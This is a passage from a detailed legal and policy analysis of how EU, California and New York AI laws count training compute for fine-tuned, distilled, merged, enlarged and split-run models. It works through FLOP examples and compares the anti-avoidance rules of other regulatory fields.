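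The wording allows compute to be totaled across runs, since it doesn't mention the number of runs or who carried them out. The June 5 version even seems to require a total. If somebody had fine-tuned a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, using another 3 × 10^25, the result would no longer have been a derivative. Without a running total, it wouldn't have been a covered model either, because the fine-tuning alone used less than 10^26 operations.

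There is also good evidence for counting a single run. The committee's analysis describes the first rule as covering a new model "initially trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to calculate the cost at "the start of training", a point that is unclear if training starts more than once. Legislators would also have had less need for a separate fine-tuning rule if the first rule already included later training.

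Adding the rounds together seems reasonable when one company plans both from the beginning. But a total wouldn't make B responsible, because a developer had to perform the training with enough compute and at sufficient cost, and B used only 2 × 10^25 operations. Nobody would have had duties for B's version, which is also the result under the better-supported reading of SB 53. Without a running total, two unconnected companies could have used at most 2 × 10^26 operations to build a model this way, 10^26 each.

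### Fixed or relative?

Leaving the cost condition aside, a fine-tuner would have reached the three limits at these amounts:

| Original run | European one-third test | California's 25% test of June 2024 | California's fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

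The fixed amount is less than a third of the original run's compute for every covered model, because the original run had to exceed 10^26 operations. It is also below the 25% test for any original run above 1.2 × 10^26.

SB 1047's fixed amount would have favoured the original developers of very large models, while relative tests favour the companies that modify them. Under the bill, the developer of a model trained with 10^27 operations would have handed over responsibility once another company fine-tuned it with 3% as much compute.

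Each approach fits a different purpose. A fixed amount is a sensible way to decide when a modifier should have duties, because a company that spends $30 million on fine-tuning can afford to test the result, whatever the size of the original model. It is a poor way to decide when the original developer's duties should end, since a 3% addition may leave most of the model's abilities and risks unchanged. SB 1047 used one number for both, although the original developer kept some responsibility because its safety protocol also had to address the possibility that somebody would use its model to create another covered model. It would have been cleaner to let both companies have duties for a while.

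The fixed amount is also much easier to apply. A modifier needs to know only its own compute and costs, and whether the original was a covered model. It could check this in the safety protocol that the bill required every developer of a covered model to publish. This avoids the European test's problems with estimation errors and secret training figures.

For covered models, SB 1047 also left fewer gaps, at least on its intended reading, because either the original developer or a large fine-tuner was responsible for every version. In Europe, it is often unclear who is responsible for changes below one third. But SB 1047 did worse with models that started below the threshold. If a company doubled a model's training compute from 6 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a one-third test would make that company responsible, but California's fixed amount wouldn't apply because the original was not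 a covered model.

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to compute and cost as criteria but did not discuss fine-tuning or derivatives. He contrasted regulating by "the cost and number of computations" with evaluating a system's actual risks. He argued that the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions whenever a large system performed them.

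The point about smaller models is a good one, and no change to the fine-tuning amount would have addressed it. A company could have specialised an uncovered model for dangerous biology work without coming near either rule's threshold. The complaint about basic functions is less convincing. The bill aimed to prevent mass casualties and comparable disasters, and a model could help cause one even if most customers use it to write emails. Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, but he did not propose a threshold to replace 10^26.

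In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of large AI companies. Newsom then convened a working group to design a framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53, the law that followed in 2025, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the $100 million condition and the fixed amount for fine-tuners.

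## Distilled, merged and enlarged models

Distillation, merging and enlargement all let a new model benefit from compute that went into other models. In enlargement, also called model expansion, a developer copies a trained model into a larger one and trains the larger one. The European Commission counts the compute used to train merged or copied weights, but not the compute used to train a distillation teacher. New York's legislators took a different approach to distilled models in 2025 and dropped it a year later.

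### What passes from teacher to student

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, without copying any of the teacher's weights. In the simplest form, the teacher generates a large amount of text and the developer trains the student on it like any other text. In the other main form, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in an existing text, and the student learns to match those probabilities. The probabilities contain more information than the text alone. If the next word is "cat", ordinary training only teaches the student to predict "cat", while the teacher's probabilities might also show that "dog" was plausible and "carburettor" wasn't.

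Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the cost into three parts. With the usual approximations, these are:

- training the student: 6 × S × D
- running the teacher: 2 × T × D
- training the teacher: 6 × T × E

S and T are the student's and teacher's parameter counts, D is the number of tokens the student trains on, and E is the number the teacher trained on.

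The Commission counts the compute used to train the student and to run a teacher that writes private training text, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The annex doesn't mention teachers that supply probabilities for the student to learn from, but running a teacher to produce them contributes to the student's capabilities, so that compute presumably counts under the Commission's general rule.

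Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run a frozen teacher when it supplies probabilities, but not when it generates text, because other developers could reuse the text. This distinction is hard to defend. Busbridge and colleagues describe storing a teacher's probabilities and using them for many students, so probabilities can be reusable too. The teacher also uses about the same compute per token either way, so a developer could lower its counted total just by switching to text.

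### A worked example

Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher model with 400 billion parameters on about 21 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 2 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a student model with 10 billion parameters on all of them.

- Training the student takes 6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Generating the text takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

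Generation takes 13 times as much compute as training the student, because the teacher is 40 times larger and a forward pass takes a third as many operations as a full training step.

| What counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's training only | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| The student's training and the generation of its data (the EU's cumulative count) | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The teacher's training as well | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

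The student's compute is above the EU's indicative threshold for general-purpose models, 10^23, on any of these counts. It is well below 10^25 unless the teacher's training is included, which brings it to five times that figure. The Commission's exclusion removes 97% of the compute behind this model.

The developer could still cross the threshold by discarding much of the text it generates, since the compute used to generate that text counts too. If it had to generate more than about 12.3 trillion tokens to get its 2 trillion, the student's total would pass 10^25. Two students with the same architecture and amount of training data could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold because one developer filtered more strictly.

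### Why leave out the teacher?

The Commission gives no reason for the exclusion, but the attribution problem that Erben and colleagues raise for auxiliary models also applies to teacher models. Even if a regulator could measure how much a teacher improved its student, it would have no reliable way to convert that improvement into a number of operations.

Counting the teacher's compute in full for each student would also count the same work repeatedly. If the developer in the example made ten students, their combined totals would include 5 × 10^26 FLOP of teacher training, ten times what the developer performed. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students would avoid this, but each student's total would fall whenever the developer made another student.

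The experiments by Busbridge and colleagues also support the exclusion. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how well each model predicted text. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through how well the teacher predicted text, so two teachers that predicted equally well produced equally good students, even if one had taken far more compute to train. Past a certain point, a better teacher made a given student worse, apparently because the student could no longer imitate it. A student's compute total would therefore be a poor guide to its abilities if it included all of the teacher's training.

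But the same study supports the main objection to the Commission's exclusion, which is that it leaves out the teacher's training, the compute that makes it possible to train a strong small model with little further compute. When Busbridge and colleagues included the teacher's training in the budget, distillation always produced a worse student than ordinary training with the same total compute. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to an amount of student training that grew with the student's size.

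How much compute the exclusion leaves out depends on why the developer trained the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that a developer spending at least 10^25 FLOP on one large student and its teacher should divide the compute about equally between training the teacher, running it and training the student. The EU's count would then cover about two-thirds of the total. Their calculation extrapolates to budgets well over a hundred times larger than any training run in the study. In the worked example, by contrast, the developer presumably trained the teacher for many purposes, and the count covers only 3% of the total.

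The exclusion seems reasonable if the teacher is also on the market and its provider has systemic-risk duties for it. It is harder to justify if the teacher is never released, making it what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer could argue that its teacher is one of these. If that argument succeeded, the developer could sell a student with a total of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP and have no systemic-risk duties for either model, unless the Commission designated the student.

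California and New York deal with this somewhat better, because anyone who has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer, even if they haven't released it. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, a large frontier developer must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could cover an unreleased teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations. But the developer wouldn't need to publish a transparency report for the student unless the student was itself a frontier model.

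### How close do students come?

Some students in the Busbridge study predicted text better than their teachers, which is possible when the student is the stronger learner. But predicting text well is only a rough indicator of what a model can do. The study also covers only students that learned from probabilities during pre-training, not the common practice of training an already capable model on a stronger model's written reasoning.

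Erben and colleagues cite results closer to this practice, from training on synthetic data. A model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. However, Erben and colleagues note that small models still seem to lack the flexibility of larger ones across different kinds of reasoning. A student can therefore come close to a much larger model on one test and remain far behind it in general.

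### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed that year, defined a frontier model in two ways. A model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. A model also qualified if a developer produced it by distilling a model that met those conditions and the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. This avoided the attribution problem, because the teacher's compute mattered only for deciding whether the teacher was over the threshold and didn't have to be added to the student's.

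The cost floor would still have excluded most small models. "Compute cost" covered only the final training run, so the cost of generating the data probably didn't count. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million pays for 5 × 10^24. The student in the worked example would have cost about $120,000 to train, and would have needed 83 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion to reach the floor. Its teacher would also have been too small, but a larger teacher wouldn't have changed the student's training cost.

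The definition of distillation had gaps as well. It covered only supervised learning, so a developer could have argued that it didn't apply to reinforcement learning in which the teacher graded the student's attempts. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", but legislators didn't say how to test for similarity. The teacher had to qualify by its own compute and cost, so a model distilled from another distilled model was exempt.

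Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, objected that the clause would burden start-ups. Its example is a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write safety protocols for events that could kill or seriously injure 100 people. This seems to misread the bill as passed. Those duties applied only to "large developers", and a company could qualify as one only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The clause would mainly have affected large companies' expensive distillations of their own models.

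The March 2026 amendment removed the clause. According to Cooley, Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the original Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Under the wording that New York now shares with California, a student model that starts from random weights isn't a modification of its teacher, so the teacher's training doesn't count. If the student starts from an existing model's weights, the training that produced those weights may count, but the teacher's training still doesn't.

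### Distillation from closed models

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its Claude models. The company attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, and alleged that the laboratories wanted the outputs to train their own models. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, OpenAI also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect model outputs.

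If the allegations are true, very little of this would show up in a compute total. Suppose each of MiniMax's exchanges contained 10,000 tokens and Claude used 200 billion parameters per token. Both numbers are guesses. The forward passes would come to

2 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^7 × 10^4) ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP,

or 0.5% of the EU's upper threshold. If one of the guesses were ten times too low, it would still be only 5%. On the same assumptions, Moonshot's exchanges would come to about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 0.2% of the estimated pre-training compute of its Kimi K2.5.

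These exchanges may have been far more useful to the laboratories than their share of compute suggests. Anthropic describes requests for step-by-step reasoning and for grades that could guide reinforcement learning. Both are much more useful per token than ordinary web text. But Anthropic has an interest in emphasising the harm, and it published no comparison between Claude and the resulting models.

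These disputes also show why a rule that counted the teacher model's training compute would be hard to enforce. MiniMax couldn't add Claude's training compute to its own total without a figure from Anthropic. Even under the existing EU rule, a laboratory that had obtained outputs through fraudulent accounts would have to admit it to correctly report the compute used to generate them.

### Merged and averaged weights

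A merged model is made directly from weights that have already been trained, so the Commission counts the compute used to train all of those weights, whether the developer combines different models or averages several versions of the same one.

This should be read in a way that avoids counting the same training repeatedly. Developers often average checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in one training run. Suppose Model A's developer averages five checkpoints, saved after 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of its run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up the compute behind each checkpoint gives 4.05 × 10^25 FLOP, although the run used only 9 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues recommend counting each piece of training once. If models share a base, the same principle means counting the base once and adding each model's further training. The Commission doesn't address shared training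 explicitly, but its wording allows this reading.

Counting each piece of training once doesn't help when the models share no training. Suppose a company downloads two unrelated models of the same design, each with 100 billion parameters and 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and averages their weights. The averaging takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, which an A100 at peak speed would finish in less than a thousandth of a second. The merged model's cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that it carries systemic risk, even if it performs worse than either original.

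It is unclear who would be responsible for the merged model. If the modification consists only of the averaging, its compute is far below a third of either model's, and the company isn't a provider under the indicative test. If the modification includes the second model's training, its compute equals the first model's, and the company is the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission's rule on merged weights concerns the model's cumulative compute and doesn't specify how to measure the modification. Counting only the averaging is better for the one-third test, because the company has done almost no training, but it leaves nobody responsible if the merged model proves unusually capable.

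In an ensemble, the models stay separate, and software sends each request to one of them or picks the best of their answers. Since this creates no new weights, Erben and colleagues wouldn't add up the models' compute, and the Commission's rule on combined weights doesn't seem to apply either.

### Starting from existing weights

When a developer builds a new model from trained weights, the Commission also counts the compute used to produce those weights. This is less straightforward when the weights come from several models than when they come from one, as when a developer builds a mixture of experts by making each trained model one of the new model's specialised parts. If ten unrelated models took 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, the Commission's rule gives a total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP before any further training.

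Erben and colleagues would instead use the largest single total, 4 × 10^24, because they expect such a model to draw mostly on abilities its parts already have. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. Their approach also fits poorly with their advice on merging, which is to add up the compute used to train each model separately. The Commission's sum probably overstates what the combined model can do, but it treats both techniques the same way and is harder to exploit.

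A developer can enlarge a model by copying its weights into part of a larger model, adding new parameters and training the result, which learns faster than a model of that size would from scratch. Because this training starts from existing weights, the EU total should include the compute used to train the small model as well as the later training. In California and New York, enlargement is plausibly a "material modification", so a company that enlarges its own model would also add the two amounts. If somebody else trained the original, it is unresolved whether the company must count that earlier compute.

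Enlargement also affects the one-third test. The ratio of added to original compute no longer equals the ratio of training tokens, because each new token takes twice as much compute if the modifier doubles the number of parameters. Suppose company B enlarges Model A from 100 billion to 200 billion parameters and trains it on the 3.3 trillion extra tokens from the earlier example. This takes

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP,

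or 44% of Model A's original compute instead of 22%. B becomes a provider, and its total of 1.3 × 10^25 puts the model above the upper threshold.

B could save compute by freezing the old parameters and training only the new ones. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for a frozen parameter instead of six. The added training would then fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 37%, which is still over a third.

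### Lowering the threshold for reused models

Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the threshold to account for the compute these techniques save. For distillation and two related techniques from reinforcement learning, they suggest two options:

- A model would be regulated whenever its teacher was above the threshold, whether or not the teacher was on the market.
- The threshold for a reused model would be about ten times lower, or 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States.

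They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, so they treated the EU's position on distillation as open.

The first option would cover the student in the worked example and close the loophole for unreleased teachers. It resembles New York's original clause but has no cost floor, so it would also cover a tiny student that had learned almost nothing dangerous. The second option would cover the same student only if the compute used for generation counts, because the student's own training used only 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

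The evidence for a factor of ten is weak. Several examples compare the sizes of teachers and students, which doesn't show how much compute a developer saves at equal performance. TinyBERT, for instance, is 7.5 times smaller than the language model it was distilled from. The tenfold savings at equal performance come from reinforcement-learning agents. Pistillo and Villalobos's own chart of distilled language models shows that the best ones match ordinary models with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. That would justify an EU threshold of 4 × 10^24, which the student, at 1.7 × 10^24, would no longer exceed.

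A single factor is also hard to reconcile with the findings of Busbridge and colleagues. They found that the saving depends on the student's size, the teacher's quality and the amount of training, and that it disappears once the student has enough compute. Pistillo and Villalobos don't specify how much of a model's training data must come from a teacher before the lower threshold applies, so a developer who used teacher-written text for 1% of the data might face the same threshold as one who used it for all of the data.

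They estimate that enlarging a model saves developers between 20% and 76% of the compute, and suggest a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. The cautious figure is based on the 76% saving, which comes from the wrong kind of model, an image model called DeiT-B. The same experiments found savings of 39% and 60% for two small language models, BERT-Base and GPT-Base. A 60% saving would imply a threshold of 4 × 10^24, and a 20% saving one of 8 × 10^24.

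Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. They argue that lower thresholds would still be manageable, because at the end of 2024 fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. But they expect that cheap techniques could increase that number considerably. Their example is Orca, a distilled model with 13 billion parameters that a team of six developed.

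## Split training runs

Developers split training for many reasons unrelated to the law. Large runs usually take two to four months, according to Erben and colleagues, and Meta used 16,384 H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B. With that many chips, some fail regularly, so developers save checkpoints during training and resume from the latest one after a failure. A developer may also release an early version and keep training it, or spread a run over several data centres because no single site has enough chips or power.

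Splitting a training run doesn't make its compute hard to count. If the number of chips changes during training, the European Commission tells providers to apply the hardware formula to each period and add the results. If they use different kinds of chip, it tells them to average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. Restarts leave a small uncertainty because, when a failure wipes out the steps since the last checkpoint, chip-hour records still include that work, although it contributed nothing to the final model. Erben and colleagues would leave out discarded branches of training, and by the same reasoning lost steps would be left out too.

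Counting compute is harder when each piece of a split training run could have been a training run in its own right. The drafters of a threshold then have to define when separate pieces count as one run. They could group pieces that went into the same weights, came from the same company, or were planned as a whole. The EU rules rely on the weights and on who did the training, regardless of why it was divided.

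### Three pieces of 4 × 10^24

If a developer splits 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training into three equal parts, each part is 40% of the EU's upper threshold, but the total is 20% above it.

| Who trains | Who has systemic-risk duties in the EU |
|---|---|
| One developer, three rounds in sequence | The developer |
| One developer, three parallel runs that it then merges | The developer, for the merged model |
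| Three related companies in sequence | The company that had the model developed, or else the last one to train it |
| Three unrelated companies in a chain | The last company |

So the EU rules cover the final model in all four cases, though for different reasons. Some other ways of splitting the same total compute would leave it outside the rules.

Under the lifecycle rule, a developer that trains a model in successive rounds adds up the compute from all of them. The total is 8 × 10^24 after two rounds and passes 10^25 halfway through the third. A round run by a contractor also counts, because work done on the provider's behalf is part of the same lifecycle.

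Continuous training makes it harder to decide when a developer should notify. A developer that adds 10^23 FLOP a week to a model at 8 × 10^24 will cross the threshold after 20 weeks, but it never commits to a final run that would obviously require notification. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer should notify when it commits to a training regime that it expects to cross the threshold within a defined period. The Commission has set no such period and asks only whether the provider can reasonably foresee the crossing. With a steady weekly schedule, that could mean notifying on the first day.

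With parallel runs, the developer first trains three separate models using 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. The Commission counts the training behind merged weights, so merging the models raises the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the merge itself takes almost no computation. The two-week notification period presumably starts when the developer can foresee the merge, which may be long after training began.

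The developer could also keep the three models separate, as an ensemble, and no model would then exceed 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues argue that an ensemble typically has no abilities that its members lack. If they are right, counting the models separately is appropriate and does not create a loophole.

There is no sharp boundary between one run in several data centres and several runs merged later. Usually, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their updates at every step. Some methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites average their weights. Averaging only once, at the end, is the same as merging separate runs. A law that treated the two cases differently would have to specify how often the copies must synchronise to count as one run. The Commission avoids this problem by counting all the training in both cases.

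### Related companies and consortia

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that places a model on the market is its provider even if another company developed the model on its behalf. A parent company that directs three subsidiaries to train the model in turn, and then sells it under its own name, is therefore the provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission doesn't presume that companies in the same group act for one another, though. A regulator would have to show that they did, using facts such as who paid for the chips, who decided what to train and who received the weights. When the run is split into three equal parts, whether they acted for one another makes little difference, because the last subsidiary would have added enough compute to become a provider even if the companies were unrelated.

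Whether one subsidiary acts for another matters a great deal if the group divides the same total differently. Say one subsidiary trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 3 × 10^24. The addition is exactly a third of the original compute, so it does not meet the one-third test, which requires more than a third. If the second subsidiary acted on the first one's behalf, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 counts and the first has systemic-risk duties. If it acted for itself, the case falls into the gap that a single modification can leave, and probably nobody has those duties. A presumption that companies under common control act for one another would settle this, and a group could be allowed to rebut it.

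When a consortium has its members develop a model and then releases it, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it decides case by case and may treat the consortium itself as the provider. This works well for a research consortium with a lead institution and a budget, but less well for a loose group of companies that share weights without appointing a coordinator, because a regulator would first have to determine whether the group is a consortium.

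### A chain of strangers

Suppose company A trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights. Company B, which has no connection to A, trains the model further with another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and company C does the same to B's version.

- B adds 100% of the original compute and becomes a provider. Its model's total is 8 × 10^24, so it has only the ordinary duties.
- C adds 50% of the compute behind B's model and becomes a provider too. Its total is 1.2 × 10^25, so it also has the systemic-risk duties.

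Erben and colleagues would have C notify once it is reasonably certain that the original training compute plus its own will exceed the threshold. C can work that out when it reserves its chips, if it knows how much compute A and B used.

The result depends on the order and size of the pieces. If A had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and B and C had each added 1.5 × 10^24, the total would be the same, but B would have added 17% of the compute already used and C 14%. Neither would be a provider under the indicative test. If the large piece came last, C would be the provider of a systemic-risk model. This difference is hard to justify by the finished model's likely abilities, since the weights have received the same amount of training in both cases.

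Another part of the guidelines may help with some chains that start outside the EU. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider, whether or not it meets the one-third test. C might then be responsible for the whole 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP even though it added only 14%. The Commission doesn't discuss how this rule applies to models that several companies have modified, but C would be the obvious candidate for provider if A and B had both excluded the EU.

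### Many small additions

Total compute can grow much further over a longer chain. If each company adds just under a third of the compute behind the version it downloaded, each step multiplies the total by almost 4/3, so after n steps it is nearly (4/3)^n times the original. If each company may instead add just under a third of the first model's compute, the total grows only to nearly 1 + n/3 times the original.

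| Number of additions | Limit based on the previous version | Limit based on the first model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 times the original | 1.33 times |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 9.99 | 3.67 |
| 27 | over 2,000 | 10 |

Almost tenfold growth takes eight steps under the more generous limit and 27 under the other. In the eight-step case, the eighth company could use about 2.5 times the original developer's compute without becoming a provider. If the first model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the eighth company's addition alone would be about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU's upper threshold.

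Eight strangers are unlikely to do this. The last addition would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for about two months at 40% utilisation, and a company with those resources would attract attention. Two or three steps are much more plausible, and enough to take a model from 6 × 10^24 FLOP to just over 10^25.

The Commission compares a modification with "the original model" but doesn't say which model that is when there have been several modifications. It could be the version the modifier started from, the first model in the chain, or the latest version whose maker counts as a provider, with all later changes added together. Under the last reading, total compute could grow by at most a third before somebody became responsible. That reading also fits the Commission's reasoning best, since the last provider to assess the model can't foresee later changes. But it could make a company a provider for adding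 1%, because earlier modifiers had already added almost a third.

A minimum contribution would protect that company. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a similar rule for the American threshold, under which fine-tuning counts once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. If the 15% limit applied separately to each step, however, the total could still compound, and tenfold growth would take 17 steps instead of about eight. A fixed minimum in FLOP would work better. With a minimum of 10^24 FLOP, companies that each stayed just below it would need about 81 additions to take a model from 9 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^25.

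Orrick's question of whether one company's successive modifications add up also applies to split training runs. Suppose a modifier trains a downloaded model four times in a year, each time with 10% of the original compute. Together the rounds come to 40%, which exceeds the one-third threshold, but each round alone is well below it. The lifecycle rule would add them up if the company were a provider, but whether it is one is still to be decided. Adding them seems clearly right, because otherwise a company could avoid the test by saving its work and calling the next day's training a new modification. The Commission could fix this with one sentence stating that "the modification" includes everything the same company, or anyone acting for it, has done to the model.

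### Divided runs in the American laws

For the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, each of the three parts becomes 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the total becomes 1.2 × 10^26. If one developer trains in sequence, California's SB 53 adds up the rounds. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that the law covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training", so a developer that plans all three rounds is covered from the first.

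How to count parallel runs is less certain, because California's legislators wrote about "the original training run", in the singular, and later changes to "a preceding foundation model". A developer could make only a weak argument that a merged model has one original run of 4 × 10^25 and that merging added almost nothing. The legislators listed what the total must include without saying that the list is complete, and California's general rules of interpretation treat the singular as including the plural. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes New York's matching provision as covering compute used in "original training runs". This is only a paraphrase, but it shows that a lawyer can naturally read the rule as covering more than one run.

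Both states count affiliates' revenue together for the $500 million test, which in New York replaced a test based on compute spending, according to Cooley. Neither law has a similar provision for compute. If three sister companies each earn $400 million and each use 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the same model, their combined revenue of $1.2 billion is over the limit. But revenue matters only if a company is a frontier developer, and on the better-supported reading of SB 53, none of the three has used enough compute to be one.

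California's attorney general could reply that the sister companies were acting for their parent, so the parent trained the model. This would be easier to argue in New York, where a "person" can be a group acting in concert. Neither argument works against unrelated companies in a chain. The law would cover the last company only if it is read as counting earlier compute toward a fine-tuner's total.

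The reported commitments in the White House accord of September 2026 don't include a method for adding up compute across split training runs. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the accord requires four layers of controls for frontier models and leaves room for federal legislation. A signatory that splits its own run presumably remains bound by its commitments, but they don't bind a company outside the accord that carries out the last third of the training.

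### Anti-avoidance rules in other fields

Other laws with numerical thresholds have had to deal with people who divide things to stay below them. Three of these laws differ in what a regulator has to prove:

| Rule | Intent to avoid the threshold | Time window | Link between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act, dividing services | Required | None | Same corporate group |
| EU merger control, staggered deals | Not required | Two years | Same buyer and seller |
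| US bank reporting, adding up cash transactions | Not required | One business day | Same person, or someone acting for them |
| US bank reporting, ban on structuring | Required | None | None |

The Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on very large online platforms, partly based on their number of users. Article 13 forbids a company from dividing its services, by contractual, technical or any other means, to stay under the user thresholds. The Act treats a whole corporate group as one undertaking, so a company can't avoid the thresholds by moving part of a service to a subsidiary.

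This would transfer easily to a developer that splits a run among its own subsidiaries. The purpose would be hard to prove, because a developer can nearly always cite a failed chip, a staged release or a shortage of power. An internal plan that set each piece just below the threshold would be good evidence, but a regulator couldn't count on finding one. The ban also wouldn't cover a chain of unrelated developers, because none of them would have split a run.

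EU merger control can treat several purchases as one deal without evidence that the buyer split them to avoid review. Companies must notify the Commission of deals when their turnover is high enough, so a buyer could try to stay below the limits by acquiring a business in parts. Under Article 5 of the Merger Regulation, such purchases between the same parties within two years count as one deal, which arises on the date of the last purchase. Anyone can apply this rule by checking the dates.

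A time window is less useful for counting the total compute behind a model. Two purchases a year apart may be unrelated, but a model's weights carry the effects of earlier training, however old. A two-year limit would only give developers a reason to wait, although waiting that long would set them back in a field where the largest runs grow about fourfold a year. The window would be more useful for repeated modifications by one company. Adding up everything the company did to a model within two years would stop it from splitting its work to stay under the threshold, without making it track every small change forever.

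American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. They must add up same-day transactions that they know are by or for the same person. Federal law also makes it a crime to break up transactions to avoid the report (known as "structuring"), even if the money is legal. The objective rule handles most cases with little effort, while the ban on structuring covers people who spread their deposits over several days or banks.

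That combination seems the best model for training compute. An objective rule could add up all the training that contributed to the final weights, whether it was done by the same company, companies under common control, or anyone acting for them or by agreement with them. A ban on deliberate splitting would then cover arrangements that the objective rule missed. Its drafters would need to define intent carefully. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement later the same year. A ban on splitting training should require only that avoiding the threshold was a main reason for the split, whether or not the company thought this was lawful.

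A finished model contains the results of all the training that went into it, so a regulator can start from the weights and work backwards. Intent therefore matters less for training than for cash split across several bank accounts, where no single deposit reveals the others. It would matter mainly where the ordinary count misses some of the compute, such as when two companies agree to take turns so that each addition stays below a third.

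### What legislators have drafted

AI bills contain parts of such a rule. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have told courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would have frustrated recovery. This anti-avoidance clause would have determined who paid after a violation, but it wouldn't have combined three subsidiaries' compute to decide whether the bill applied.

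The July 2025 draft of SB 53 added up deaths and damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Legislators could have used the same phrase for training compute, so that all the training rounds in a single scheme counted together. That test would cover unrelated companies that cooperate, but not a stranger who independently downloads the weights.

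*The Great American AI Act*, a federal discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte (June 2026), has a definition based on one entity controlling another through an intermediary, or on both being under common control. Language like this would establish which companies are related, but a compute threshold would still need a separate provision requiring their training to be counted together.

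Enforcing any of these rules requires a way to detect divided training. Erben and colleagues warn that a determined provider might evade checks by spreading work over several cloud companies, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission has less reach. They suggest comparing a model's benchmark results with its declared compute, cross-checking different estimates and protecting employees who report violations. Benchmark results help because they reflect the finished model, however many companies or data centres the provider used to train it. But they give only a rough estimate of compute, so they are more likely to expose a provider that declares a tenth of the true total than one that declares 9 × 10^24 instead of 1.2 × 10^25.

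## How much capability added training buys

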